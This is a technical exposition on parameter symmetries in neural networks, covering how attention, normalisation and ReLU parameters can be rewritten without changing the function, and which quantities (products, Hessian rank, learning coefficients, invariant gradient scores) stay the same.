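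Rotary attention has fewer redundant parameters than plain attention, so the class of functions it represents has more dimensions. Tran and colleagues conclude from this that the class is strictly larger, but having more dimensions does not imply that it contains every function plain attention can represent.

Grouped-query attention reduces the freedom further, because its heads share value matrices as well as key matrices. Choosing M for a shared key matrix fixes it for every query matrix in the group, and choosing N for a shared value matrix fixes it for all the corresponding output matrices. For a layer with 12 query heads of width 64, the free dimensions are:

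| Attention layer | Query–key | Value–output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate keys and values | 12 × 64² = 49,152 | 49,152 | 98,304 |
| The same, with rotary encoding | 12 × 64 = 768 | 49,152 | 49,920 |
| Four shared key-value heads | 4 × 64² = 16,384 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
| The same, with rotary encoding | 4 × 64 = 256 | 16,384 | 16,640 |

If the residual stream has width 768, the four kinds of matrix in the first layer hold about 2.36 million weights, and 98,304 is one twenty-fourth of them. The counts leave out biases and assume full-rank matrices. Varadarajan, More and colleagues (2026) prove in *Symmetries and Singularities* that a full-rank query–key pair has exactly d² directions of movement that leave its product unchanged to first order.

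The mixing of LoRA factors described earlier, B → BG and A → G⁻¹A, has r² degrees of freedom for each adapted matrix, or 256 at rank 16. People usually distribute adapters separately from the base model. Someone who may edit only the adapter can't mix the base model's head coordinates, because that would change its frozen weights, so they can reparameterise the model mainly by rewriting the adapter's factors.

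### What is proved about completeness

A list of rewritings can show that some claims about parameters are arbitrary, but showing that the remaining claims are not arbitrary requires a proof that the list is complete.

Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, prove this for a layer of plain attention without biases. Suppose two such layers give the same output for every sequence of every length. Then they differ only by a reordering of heads and by the matrices M and N inside each head, provided that:

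- no head is wider than the residual stream;
- the query–key and value–output products of every head have full rank;
- within each layer, no two heads have the same query–key product.

The proof first shows that heads with different query–key products cannot cancel one another on every input. The difference between the two layers is zero on every input, so each head must have a partner in the other layer with the same two products. Any two full-rank factorisations of the same product differ by an invertible matrix, which here is M or N.

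The proof's conditions also affect credit. If two heads have the same query–key product, they attend identically, and the function depends only on the sum of their value–output products. We can move any part of this sum from one head to the other. Rescaling cannot change the score a head gets when we remove it whole, but moving part of the sum can make that score almost anything. Missing rank has a similar effect, since a row of zeros in W_Q lets the corresponding row of W_K take any value without changing the function. Randomly chosen weights satisfy the conditions with probability one, but training does not choose weights at random. If two heads attend almost identically, we can still move parts of their output between them with little change to the function.

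Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, extend the claim to whole models, again for generic parameters. They count over 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a transformer with 110 million parameters, which matches 12 layers with 98,304 each. In pretrained GPT-2 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, transformations in their symmetry group preserved the outputs to machine precision, and transformations outside it caused large errors. The group contains only the reordering of heads and the mixing inside them. Reordering hidden units or changing GPT-2's key biases also leaves the outputs exactly unchanged, so the characterization can be complete only for the matrices of the attention heads. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* states as its main result that, with rotary encoding, the rotations and stretches of Tran and colleagues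 are the only freedom on the query–key side.

For networks with one hidden layer of tanh units, Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that reordering and sign flips are the only rewritings unless the network has a redundant unit. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, by Farrugia-Roberts, covers the exceptions. A unit is redundant if its outgoing weight is zero, if its incoming weight is zero (making its output constant), or if its incoming weight and bias match those of another unit, with or without a change of sign. Farrugia-Roberts's algorithm removes such units one by one, makes the remaining incoming weights positive and sorts the units, so all equivalent networks end in the same canonical form. Redundant networks have measure zero, so a random choice of parameters would almost never produce one. But Farrugia-Roberts warns that training doesn't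 choose parameters at random and may tend towards simple solutions with spare units.

ReLU networks are harder because a unit that is switched off can hide what comes before it. Consider

y = ReLU(ReLU(x) − 1)

ReLU(ReLU(x) − 1) and ReLU(ReLU(x + 5) − 6) both equal ReLU(x − 1). In general, we can add any t ≥ −1 to the inner bias of the first version and subtract it from the outer bias without changing the function. The inner unit switches on at x = 0 in the first version and at x = −5 in the second, so "this unit detects positive inputs" is true only of the first. No rescaling or reordering of units turns one version into the other.

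Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, give a complete description for generic networks with two hidden layers, where the first hidden layer is no wider than the input. When the first hidden layer has at least two units, such a network has extra rewritings in exactly three cases:

- A second-layer unit has only negative weights and a negative bias. Its inputs are never negative, so it never switches on.
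- A second-layer unit has only positive weights and a positive bias. It never switches off and acts as a linear unit.
- One first-layer unit feeds every second-layer unit with a positive weight, and all other second-layer weights and biases are negative. This is the wider version of the example above.

How often these cases occur depends on the layer widths. Gegenfurtner and colleagues bound the share of parameter space, by volume, in which reordering and rescaling are the only rewritings. With ten units in each hidden layer, the share is between 99.0 and 99.5 per cent. With three units in one hidden layer and 64 in the next, it is at most 1.6 per cent, because the numbers in a row of only four often all have the same sign. Trained networks may not follow these proportions.

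For deeper networks, Grillo and Montúfar prove in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) that if the input and every hidden layer have width at least two, there is an open region of parameter space where reordering and rescaling hidden units are the only ways to change the parameters without changing the function. In that region, the number of independent directions in which the function can change is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. A network with 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 20 units and one output has 661 parameters and 621 such directions. But they also construct open regions where no unit is superfluous and other parameter changes still preserve the function, so removing redundant units does not always make the parameters unique up to reordering and rescaling.

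A catalogue of rewritings built by checking neighbouring pairs of layers also cannot be complete for ReLU networks in general. Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct three ReLU layers in which the first two together are unique up to reordering and rescaling, as are the last two, but all three together are not. The first layer can produce only a limited range of signals, so part of what the third layer does doesn't show in the network's output.

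### Gains in normalisation layers

RMSNorm, the normalisation layer in many current language models, divides a vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each dimension by a learned gain:

RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ n(x), where n(x) = x / √(mean of x² + ε)

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A matrix W that reads the result computes

W(g ⊙ n(x)) = (W·diag(g))·n(x)

where diag(g) is the diagonal matrix with the gains on its diagonal. The gain gᵢ multiplies column i of W, and the function uses only the combination. We can therefore multiply gᵢ by any nonzero c and divide the column by c. If no gain is zero, we can set them all to one and store their values in W.

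Suppose two dimensions have gains 0.5 and 2, and the columns they multiply have norms 4 and 1. The second dimension's gain makes it look four times as important as the first. Absorbing the gains into the columns sets both gains to 1 and gives both columns norm 2, so the two dimensions have the same effective size.

Several matrices usually take the same normalised signal as input. The gain before an attention layer feeds the query, key and value matrices of every head. This gain can still be chosen freely, but all these matrices must change together to compensate. It also has no single effective size. If the gain is 2, its effective size is 2 for a query column of norm 1 and 0.2 for a value column of norm 0.1. Even these sizes are not observables, because the mixing matrices M and N change the column norms. Absorbing the gain removes one ambiguity, but only the paired products avoid the others.

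Absorption also makes it possible to rotate the residual stream. Once the gains are one, RMSNorm commutes with any rotation Q, because a rotation does not change a vector's length. Multiplying every matrix that writes to the stream by Q, and every matrix that reads from it by the inverse of Q, therefore leaves the model's function unchanged. For a stream of width 768, the choice of Q adds 768 × 767 / 2 = 294,528 degrees of freedom for the whole model. There is then no more reason to assign a meaning to dimension 300 of the stream than to any other direction. Wang and Wang's symmetry group does not include these rotations, although some of the architectures that their claim covers allow them.

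Published models differ greatly in the size of their gains. *Zero-centered Re-parameterization of LayerNorm*, a post by Liu, Costello and Costello (2025) for the company Ceramic AI, reports the average gain in each normalisation layer of several open models. In Gemma 3 some averages reached about 300 and others were negative, while those in Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 lay between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues suggest weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, as one explanation. If it acts on the matrices but not on the gains, the gains may grow to make up for the shrinking matrices. They had no experiments at that scale to test this. Whatever the cause, a gain of 300 is by itself little evidence of how strongly a dimension acts.

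Liu and colleagues also recommend writing a gain as 1 + ω and training ω, which is a change of coordinates. In their test on a model with 500 million parameters, the differences were largely within the noise. But the choice matters to anyone who ranks stored parameters by size, because a gain of 1, which passes its signal on at full strength, is then stored as ω = 0.

A gain stops being free when something that reads it cannot compensate. This happens in several common designs:

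- **Tied embeddings.** Some models use one matrix both to turn tokens into vectors and to score the vocabulary at the end. Absorbing the last gain into this matrix would also change the vectors that enter the model.
- **A reader without weights.** In the original transformer design, the normalised signal goes to the next layer and also directly into the next residual addition. The direct path has no matrix that could undo a change of gain.
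- **Shared matrices.** If one matrix reads from two normalisation layers with different gains, it cannot absorb both.
- **A nonlinearity in between.** A gain applied directly before tanh, SiLU or softmax changes the shape of the response, and later weights cannot restore it.

In all these designs, the function restricts the gain more tightly, and comparing its values makes more sense.

### Batch-norm gains as channel importance

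Image networks often use batch normalisation, which standardises each channel over a batch of examples and then applies a gain γ and an offset β. Standardising cancels any positive scaling of the preceding filter, so during training we can double that filter without adjusting anything else. A ReLU and another convolution usually follow. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive constant c multiplies its output by c, so we can also multiply γ and β by c and divide the next layer's weights for that channel by c.

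In *Learning Efficient Convolutional Networks through Network Slimming* (2017), Zhuang Liu and colleagues used γ to measure a channel's importance. They added a penalty proportional to |γ| during training, removed the channels with the smallest gains across the whole network, and trained the remaining network further. In *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers* (2018), Jianbo Ye and colleagues objected that a small norm need not mean little information, partly because one can shrink the parameters of one layer and enlarge those of the next to compensate. They still penalised the gains, but they removed a channel only once its output had become constant, and moved the constant into the next layer's biases. Rescaling does not affect this criterion, because a gain of zero stays zero when multiplied by any constant, whereas a small nonzero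 gain can be made large.

Slimming has a partial defence, because the penalties make some settings on the orbit cheaper than others. Let a be the size of a channel's gain and b the norm of its outgoing weights. With a penalty λ on the gain and weight decay μ on the weights, the cost at scale c is

λca + μb²/(2c²)

The penalty is lowest when c³ = μb²/(λa), where the gain equals (μ/λ)^(1/3)·(ab)^(2/3). If training reaches this balance, ranking channels by their gains gives the same order as ranking them by the product ab, which the rescaling does not change. However, most such networks normalise again after the next convolution, so the sizes of that convolution's filters are also free and the function no longer fixes ab. A single threshold for the whole network may therefore be applied to gains that have different scales in different layers.

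Later results also weakened the reading of gains as importance. In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (2019), Zhuang Liu and colleagues trained pruned architectures, including some found by slimming, from random weights. These networks did about as well as pruned networks that kept their weights. Slimming can therefore find good layer widths even if the channels it keeps were not the important ones.

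### Temperatures and residual-branch scales

Some attention heads have a learned temperature τ that multiplies all scores before the softmax. Multiplying τ by c and dividing W_Q by c leaves the softmax inputs unchanged, so a large τ alone does not show that the head concentrates on few tokens. How sharply it concentrates depends on τ together with the query–key product.

If the model scales queries and keys to unit length before the dot product, the scores cannot exceed τ in size, and rescaling W_Q does not change them. W_Q's scale therefore can no longer compensate for a change in τ, so the temperatures of different heads become comparable. Models that use RMSNorm for this step usually have a gain for each query and key coordinate. Without rotary encoding, only the products of matching query and key gains affect the scores. With rotary encoding after the normalisation, one can still trade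 scale between the query and key gains, but only by the same factor for both coordinates of a rotating pair.

A residual-branch scale α controls how much a layer adds to the residual stream:

x → x + αF(x)

If a branch F ends in a matrix, we can multiply its scale α by c and divide that matrix and its bias by c without changing the function. A branch with α = 0.1 can therefore add as much as one with α = 1. If F ends in a normalisation layer with gains, we can rescale α and those gains in the same way. A value of exactly zero is still meaningful, because it switches the branch off however we rescale the parameters. If F ends in a normalisation layer without gains, no other parameter can compensate for a change in α, so changing its size changes the function.

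### Exact and approximate rewritings

All the cancellations above are exact in ordinary arithmetic, except that batch normalisation removes the scale of the preceding filter only approximately, because of the constant ε. The same constant affects a rescaling of the whole residual stream in models that normalise the input of every layer. This rescaling multiplies the embeddings, and every matrix and bias that writes to the stream, by c. Each RMSNorm divides c out again, exactly only if ε = 0, and if the embeddings are tied, dividing the last gain by c corrects the output. If the stream has a root-mean-square size of 1 and ε is 10⁻⁵, scaling by 0.01 shrinks the normalised signal by about 5 per cent.

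A second complication is that, after training, batch normalisation uses a stored mean and variance instead of the current batch's. Doubling the filter then changes the output unless one also doubles the stored mean and quadruples the stored variance. These numbers are in the model file, but the optimiser does not train them, and they are easy to leave out of a list of weights and gains.

Computers also round, so multiplying a weight by 3 can introduce a small error. Multiplying by a power of two changes only the weight's exponent, so the result is exact unless it is too large or too small to store.

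Other rewritings hold only for some inputs. SiLU is almost linear for large positive inputs, where doubling the input from 4 to 8 multiplies the output by 2.04. Rescaling would therefore change little for a gate that always receives large positive inputs, but would fail for one that often receives inputs near 1. Zhao and colleagues distinguish rewritings that preserve the output for all inputs, those that preserve it only for a particular batch, and those that preserve only an average over the data. For example, if A is an invertible matrix that leaves the average input unchanged, replacing W by WA⁻¹ keeps the average output of a linear layer but can change every individual output. A test on a finite set of examples cannot distinguish an exact rewriting from one that works only on those examples. If a ReLU unit stays off throughout the test, changing its outgoing weights has no effect on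 the results, but it can change the output for other inputs that switch the unit on.

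## Mathematical evidence: what stays the same

### Observables

Every parameter setting computes exactly one function, so an architecture's settings fall into separate sets, one for each function it can compute. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) gives the argument. Each setting makes the same predictions as itself. If A makes the same predictions as B, then B makes the same predictions as A, and if B also agrees with C, then A agrees with C. Any relation with these properties divides a space into non-overlapping sets, each of which can be treated as a single point. For y = g·w·x, each set contains all pairs (g, w) with the same product g·w, so the sets form a line with one point for each value of the product.

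In *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models*, Plummer (2026) defines an observable as a function on the set of distributions that a model can produce. Plummer shows that a quantity computed from the parameters has the same value at all equivalent settings exactly when it can be computed from the distribution alone. The same holds with input-output functions in place of distributions.

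The output at a given input passes this test, because computing it requires only the function. So does the loss on a dataset, which compares outputs with correct answers, unless it also penalises large weights. The input gradient, which measures how fast the output changes with the input, passes too, because two functions that agree at every input have the same slope at every input. In the small model the input gradient is g·w, which is 6 at both (2, 3) and (6, 1). Two networks that agree only on a finite test set, such as a thousand images, can still have different input gradients at those images.

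Whether a quantity is an observable also depends on what counts as the model's output. The logit of a single word is an observable if the model outputs logits, but not if it outputs probabilities, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Observables can describe a model's structure as well as its outputs. Plummer simulated a regression whose predictions depend on a matrix and tested whether that matrix had a given rank. The test became more powerful as the sample grew, while its false-alarm rate stayed near the chosen level. The simulations kept the smallest nonzero singular value bounded away from zero, because a matrix with a tiny singular value is hard to distinguish from one of lower rank.

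### Paired products and the rewritings that change them

In an attention head with query matrix W_Q and key matrix W_K, the score between tokens x and x′ is xᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)x′. The mixing inside a head described earlier leaves both W_QᵀW_K and the value–output product W_OW_V unchanged.

Any two full-rank factorisations of the same product differ only by such mixing, so any quantity that stays the same under all such mixing is a function of the product. For example, no choice of M changes which residual-stream directions W_Q maps to zero, and one can compute these directions from W_QᵀW_K alone.

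A product of parameters can receive a definite credit even when its individual factors cannot. Take the model y = g₁w₁·x + g₂w₂·x², and suppose training moves the products g₁w₁ and g₂w₂ from 2 and 1 to 5 and 2. At x = 1 the output rises from 3 to 7, and the products get credits of 3 and 1 however each checkpoint splits them into g and w. The credits are definite because x and x² are different functions. If both terms multiplied x, one could move any amount from one product to the other without changing the output, as with two heads that attend identically.

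Rewritings that also change parameters outside the head can change even the paired products. If a normalisation layer precedes the head, doubling the gain of dimension i and halving column i of each matrix that reads it halves row i and column i of W_QᵀW_K, and quarters the entry where they cross. Including the gains in the product, as diag(g)W_QᵀW_K diag(g), removes this ambiguity. A rotation Q of the residual stream turns a product C into QCQᵀ, which changes its entries but not its rank or singular values. A claim that dimension 300 of the stream interacts strongly with dimension 12 therefore depends on the parameterisation, while a claim that the head has three strong query–key directions does not. Rescaling the whole stream by c multiplies every value–output product by c, so for these products only the ratios between singular values stay the same.

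With rotary position encoding, W_QᵀW_K stays the same under every permitted reparameterisation, but it determines the attention scores only between tokens at the same position. A full description of the head needs W_QᵀR(m − n)W_K for every distance m − n.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) considers an even wider class of equivalents by comparing two models whose internal computations may have nothing in common. If both models produce the same logits, their final hidden states have the same number of dimensions and span the whole space, and their output matrices have full rank, then a unique invertible matrix converts the final hidden states of one model into those of the other. (If the output layers have biases, the conversion can include a constant shift.) An invertible matrix can stretch some directions more than others, so the lengths of hidden states, the angles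 between them and the singular values of the output matrix can all differ between the two models. But any linear score computed from the first model's final hidden states has a linear counterpart in the second model that gives every input the same score. A score that uses only a few products of coordinates generally has no counterpart with equally few terms.

### Curvature

The curvature of the loss around a trained setting shows how part of a quantity can survive a rewriting while the rest does not. Suppose the small model should output 1 when x = 1, and let the loss be

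L = ½(gw − 1)²

The matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian, at any setting with gw = 1 is

H = [[w², 1], [1, g²]]

Its determinant is g²w² − 1 = 0, so one eigenvalue is zero and the other is the sum of the diagonal entries, g² + w². The eigenvalues are therefore 2 and 0 at (1, 1), but 100.01 and 0 at (10, 0.1). The eigenvector for the zero eigenvalue is (g, −w), which points along the orbit.

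The number of zeros survives because of how the Hessian transforms. If J is the matrix that converts small changes in the old parameters into changes in the new ones, the new Hessian is

H′ = (J⁻¹)ᵀ H J⁻¹

Multiplying by invertible matrices in this way can change the size of the nonzero eigenvalues but not how many eigenvalues are positive, negative or zero. The formula holds at every parameter setting if the change of coordinates is linear, as rescaling and mixing are, but otherwise only where the gradient is zero. For example, the loss L = w has no curvature in w, but with u = log w it becomes eᵘ, which curves upwards.

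At most settings, the number of zero eigenvalues of the Hessian equals the number of independent directions along the orbit. Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*, make this precise for networks with one hidden layer. They call a setting regular if the only small parameter changes that leave the function unchanged to first order are those along the orbit. Settings with zero-weight units or duplicate units are typically not regular, and the Hessian can have more zero eigenvalues there. For example, if the small model should output 0, the settings (2, 0) and (0, 0) both fit perfectly, but the Hessian has rank 1 at the first and rank 0 at the second. These settings compute the same function but lie on different orbits, so the Hessian's rank is not an observable, even though it is constant along each orbit.

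### The dispute over flat minima

According to a long-standing conjecture, networks generalise better (make fewer errors on new data) if training ends in a flat region of the loss. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) tested whether three definitions of flatness stay the same when ReLU layers are rescaled in a way that changes no prediction and so cannot affect generalisation.

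One definition of sharpness uses the largest eigenvalue or the trace of the Hessian. Dinh and colleagues prove that rescaling can make the largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large, provided the Hessian is not zero. Another definition uses the highest loss within a fixed distance of the minimum. In the small model, the highest loss within a distance of 0.1 is about 0.01 for the minimum at (1, 1) and about 0.5 for the one at (10, 0.1).

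The third definition is the volume of the connected region around the minimum in which the loss stays low. It fails differently, because this volume is infinite for every minimum where neither layer is zero. In the small model, the settings with g between 1 and G whose product is within 0.1 of 1 cover an area of 0.2·ln G, which grows without limit as G does. For two layers of weights, the proof rescales a small box of low-loss settings around the minimum. If the layers have different numbers of weights, rescaling can make the box's volume arbitrarily large. If the numbers are equal, the volume stays the same, but infinitely many non-overlapping copies of the box fit along the orbit.

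Kristiadi and colleagues replied that flatness measures change because people leave out the metric, the matrix G that says how long a parameter change is. (This G is neither a gain nor a mixing matrix.) In ordinary coordinates G is the identity, so it is easy to forget, but after a change of coordinates it is (J⁻¹)ᵀGJ⁻¹. They therefore measure flatness at a minimum by the eigenvalues of G⁻¹H, which becomes

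G′⁻¹H′ = J(G⁻¹H)J⁻¹

A conversion of this form leaves the eigenvalues, trace and determinant unchanged. For example, the minimum at (1, 1) can be described in the coordinates g′ = 10g and w′ = w/10. The Hessian then has eigenvalues 100.01 and 0, and the identity metric becomes diag(0.01, 100). Multiplying the Hessian on the left by the inverse of this metric gives [[1, 100], [0.01, 1]], whose eigenvalues are 2 and 0, as in the original coordinates.

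This settles the matter for changes of coordinates but not for rewritings, which Kristiadi and colleagues leave to future work. Someone who opens a model file and finds (10, 0.1) does not know whether to use the identity metric, which gives a curvature of 100.01, or diag(0.01, 100), which gives 2. Getting the same curvature everywhere on the orbit requires a metric that varies from setting to setting in step with the rewriting. The metric diag(1/g², 1/w²), which measures relative changes in each parameter, has this property and gives a curvature of 2 at every setting with gw = 1. Four times that metric also has this property but gives a curvature of ½. Invariance therefore does not determine a unique metric, and whether one function has a flatter minimum than another can still depend on which metric is chosen.

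Dong and Cheng define a metric by how far a parameter change moves the outputs on the training inputs, and they ignore movement along the orbit. For the small model at x = 1, this amounts to using p = gw as the only coordinate. The loss is then ½(p − 1)², which has a curvature of 1.

Defenders of flatness point to empirical results. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) grants that one can construct counterexamples, but cites a comparison of more than 40 complexity measures in which the sharpness measures were among the best predictors of generalisation. It also notes that training methods designed to avoid sharp minima improve test accuracy. These findings are compatible with the result of Dinh and colleagues, because the correlation concerns settings that training reaches, and these may be only a small part of each orbit. Among those settings, sharpness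 can be a useful predictor of test error, but it cannot by itself explain it, since rescaling a network changes its sharpness without changing its test error.

### The Fisher metric and the neural tangent kernel

The Fisher metric measures how far a model's predictions move when its parameters change. Shirodkar (2026), in *Dead Directions*, describes it as the standard instrument for finding which directions in parameter space the data constrain. It is a matrix F, built from the gradients of the log-probability that the model gives to the data, and the squared length of a small parameter change dθ is dθᵀF dθ. If the small model predicts y with Gaussian noise of variance 1, and the inputs have a mean square of 1, the squared length is

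(w dg + g dw)²

This is the squared change in the product gw, so a given change in the function gives the same value in every gauge. But the entries of F depend on the gauge, and so does its nonzero eigenvalue, which is 13 at (2, 3) and 37 at (6, 1). The rank of F is constant along an orbit, and so is the rank of the Hessian if the points on the orbit are minima.

Movement along an orbit has a Fisher length of zero, as Varadarajan and colleagues show for the mixing of query and key matrices. F therefore has no inverse, which methods such as the natural gradient need. According to Kristiadi and colleagues, the usual fix is damping, which adds a constant to the diagonal of F, but the result no longer measures only changes in the predictions. Suppose a natural-gradient step should raise the product by 0.01 to first order. With a damping constant of 1, it raises the product by 0.0067 at (1, 1)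 and by 0.0099 at (10, 0.1). The pseudoinverse, which leaves out the zero directions, gives 0.01 at both points.

The neural tangent kernel describes how a small gradient step that raises the output at one input x′ changes the output at another input x. Its definition is

Θ(x, x′) = Σᵢ (∂f(x)/∂θᵢ)(∂f(x′)/∂θᵢ)

In the small model the kernel is (g² + w²)·x·x′, which is 13·x·x′ at (2, 3) and 37·x·x′ at (6, 1). The larger kernel at (6, 1) explains why the training step described earlier raised the output more there. In general, if D is the matrix of output gradients for a set of inputs, the kernel is DDᵀ, and a reparameterisation changes it to D(JᵀJ)⁻¹Dᵀ. The two agree for every D only when JᵀJ is the identity. Reordering units, flipping signs and rotating the residual stream meet this condition, but rescaling does not. Any invertible J preserves the kernel's rank, and the whole kernel stays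 the same if the metric that defines the gradient step is converted to the new parameters.

### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions, measures complexity by how quickly the volume of good settings shrinks as one demands a better fit. Let K(θ) be the average loss above its minimum. Varadarajan and colleagues define the local learning coefficient λ through an integral over a small neighbourhood of a minimum:

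Z(τ) = ∫ exp(−τK(θ)) φ(θ) dθ

where φ is a smooth positive density. For large τ, Z falls in proportion to τ^(−λ), apart from a possible logarithmic factor. Equivalently, the volume of nearby settings with K below a small threshold e shrinks roughly as e^λ.

Near (1, 1) in the small model, the settings with loss below e form a strip whose width is proportional to √e, so λ = ½. Near (10, 0.1) the strip is about seven times narrower, but its width is still proportional to √e, so λ is again ½. Any change of coordinates that is smooth in both directions multiplies small volumes near the minimum by an almost constant factor, which changes the size of Z but not the rate at which it falls. Discrete rewritings, such as reordering units, do not change λ either, because they only create separate copies of the same neighbourhood.

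For a query–key pair with residual width d and head width k, Varadarajan and colleagues derive

λ = (2dk − k²)/2

The formula assumes that only the pair is trained, that its product has full rank, and that every small change to the product changes the attention weights. With d = 768 and k = 64, the pair has 98,304 weights. Mixing accounts for 4,096 dimensions, and λ is half the remaining 94,208, or 47,104. With d = k = 1, the formula gives the ½ found above.

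The coefficient also depends on how fast the loss rises in directions where the Hessian is zero. According to Shirodkar, a single direction in which K rises as t²ᵏ at distance t contributes 1/(2k), where k is now a whole number. If the target is y = 0, the models y = w²x and y = w³x both have a Hessian of zero at w = 0, but their coefficients are ¼ and ⅙.

Like the rank of the Hessian, the local coefficient λ can differ between equivalent settings on different orbits. The model y = g·w²·x outputs zero for every x at both (g, w) = (1, 0) and (0, 1), but λ is ¼ at the first and ½ at the second. λ is also a single number for a whole neighbourhood, so it cannot divide credit between a gain and a weight.

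### Deriving scores that survive rewriting

In the next section's experiments, Kim's repairs for gradient scores produce the same parameter rankings for rescaled copies of a trained model. The derivation of each repair shows how much the parameterisation can change without changing the rankings.

The simplest repair multiplies the norm of a block of weights by the norm of its gradient. The scale cancels only if the rewriting uses a single factor for the whole block. Suppose a block has weights (1, 1) and gradients (1, 3). The score is √2 × √10, or about 4.5. Multiplying only the first weight by 10 makes the weights (10, 1) and the gradients (0.1, 3), and the score rises to about 30. Multiplying each weight by its own gradient and adding the absolute values gives 4 in both cases, because this score stays the same even when each weight has a separate factor.

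Neither version survives mixing, but the signed sum does. For a product M = BA, adding up weight times gradient over all the entries of A gives

Σ A ⊙ ∇_A L = Σ M ⊙ Z

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries and Z is the gradient of the loss with respect to M. The right-hand side contains only M and Z, so no rewriting of the factors can change it. The same sum over B has the same value. It measures how fast the loss changes as one scales up the whole product, and it can be zero even when Z is large, because positive and negative terms cancel.

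Balancing instead gives each pair equal norms before one takes gradients, by replacing (B, A) with (cB, A/c), where

c = √(‖A‖/‖B‖)

Both norms are now √(‖A‖·‖B‖). For the rescaled pair (dB, A/d), the formula gives c/d instead of c, so the balanced pair is the same. However, this simple form of balancing does not undo mixing. For the two earlier factorisations of the matrix M with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), balancing gives each factor a norm of 2.1 in the first factorisation and 4.7 in the second.

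A stricter balance handles mixing by splitting the singular values of M evenly between the factors. Varadarajan and colleagues use this balance to set up their analysis. In the example, both factors become diag(√3, 1). This fixes the coordinates up to order and sign if the nonzero singular values are all different, but if two are equal, one can still rotate the corresponding coordinates into each other.

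Kim's score on the product matrix needs no such choice. The chain rule gives the gradients of the factors as

∇_A L = BᵀZ and ∇_B L = ZAᵀ

Each one combines Z with the size of the other factor. Dividing out BᵀB from the first leaves the part of Z that lies in the column space of B, and dividing out AAᵀ from the second leaves the part in the row space of A. The two parts overlap, so the score adds their squared sizes and subtracts the overlap once:

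S² = ‖Π_B Z‖² + ‖ZΠ_A‖² − ‖Π_B ZΠ_A‖²

where Π_B and Π_A project onto the two spaces. Mixing changes the basis of each space but not the space itself, so S is the same for every factorisation of M, as long as both factors have full rank. In the small model each of the three terms is z², where z is the slope of the loss with respect to gw, and S is |z|.

The score leaves out the part of Z that lies outside both spaces, since no small change to the factors can move M in that direction. It also depends on the units of whatever enters M. Doubling the gain in front of M and halving M to compensate doubles both Z and S. Kim also cautions that an invariant score may still be a poor guide to which components a model needs. For example, a score of 1 for every head would pass every test of invariance without distinguishing between the heads.

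The lowest value an unrepaired gradient norm can reach is an invariant. Kim finds that, if both factor gradients have full rank, mixing can give their joint norm any value from √(2‖∇_B L·∇_A L‖*) upwards, where ‖·‖* is the sum of the singular values. This matters for gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient whose norm exceeds a threshold. In the small model with gw = 6 and z = 1, the lowest norm is √12, or about 3.5, so a threshold of 3 causes clipping in every gauge. With a threshold of 5, clipping occurs at (6, 1), where the norm is 6.1, but not at (2, 3), where it is 3.6.

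The table compares these quantities. The last column assumes that one writes the function in new coordinates, related smoothly and invertibly to the old ones, and takes all derivatives with respect to the new coordinates.

| Quantity | Rescaling a pair | Mixing inside a product | Smooth change of coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs, loss, input gradients | same | same | same |
| Paired product gw or BA | same | same | same |
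| A single weight, gain or parameter gradient | changes | changes | changes |
| Slope × small change, for one parameter | same if both checkpoints share the factor | changes; the total is the same | same if each coordinate converts separately |
| Gradient × weight, for one parameter | same | changes | changes |
| Gradient × weight, signed sum over one factor | same | same | changes |
| Weight norm × gradient norm | same for one factor per block | changes | changes |
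| Gradient norm after balancing norms | same | changes | changes |
| Kim's score on the product | same | same | formula requires B and A |
| Rank of the Hessian (at a minimum), Fisher metric or tangent kernel | same | same | same |
| Eigenvalues of the Hessian or Fisher metric; tangent kernel | change | change unless the mixing is a rotation | change |
| Hessian eigenvalues at a minimum, with a converted metric | same | same | same |
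| Local learning coefficient | same | same | same |

The quantities marked "same" in every column describe the whole function, a whole product or a whole neighbourhood of settings, and none of them measures the credit given to an individual weight or gain.

### Canonical forms disagree

A canonical form gives each parameter a definite credit. Consider again the change from 2x to 6x. If the rule makes the gain and the weight equal, the checkpoints become (√2, √2) and (√6, √6). The gain rises by √6 − √2 and the average weight is (√6 + √2)/2, so the Shapley rule credits the gain with (6 − 2)/2 = 2, and the weight also gets 2. If the rule sets the weight to 1, the checkpoints become (2, 1) and (6, 1), and the gain gets all 4. Setting the gain to 1 gives all 4 to the weight.

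These rules belong to a family in which a model with product p has gain pˢ and weight p¹⁻ˢ. Setting s = ½ makes the gain and weight equal in size, and s = 1 keeps the weight fixed. At s = ⅔, the gain gets a credit of 2.64 and the weight 1.36. Network slimming would lead to this division if training reached the balance between its penalty on gains and ordinary weight decay, because the gain is then proportional to p^(2/3). At s = 2, the gain gets 10.67 and the weight −6.67. Every rule in the family gives the same answer for all rescaled copies of the two checkpoints, so invariance is no reason to prefer one rule over another.

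Different canonical forms can also rank the same components differently. Suppose each component is the product of a factor g and a weight w. Component X has a product of 4, and the loss has a slope of 1 with respect to it. Component Y has a product of 1 and a slope of 2.5. The squared joint gradient norm of a component is z²(g² + w²), where z is the slope. If g and w are equal in size, X scores 8 and Y scores 12.5, so Y ranks first. If w is fixed at 1, X scores 17 and Y still scores 12.5, so X ranks first.

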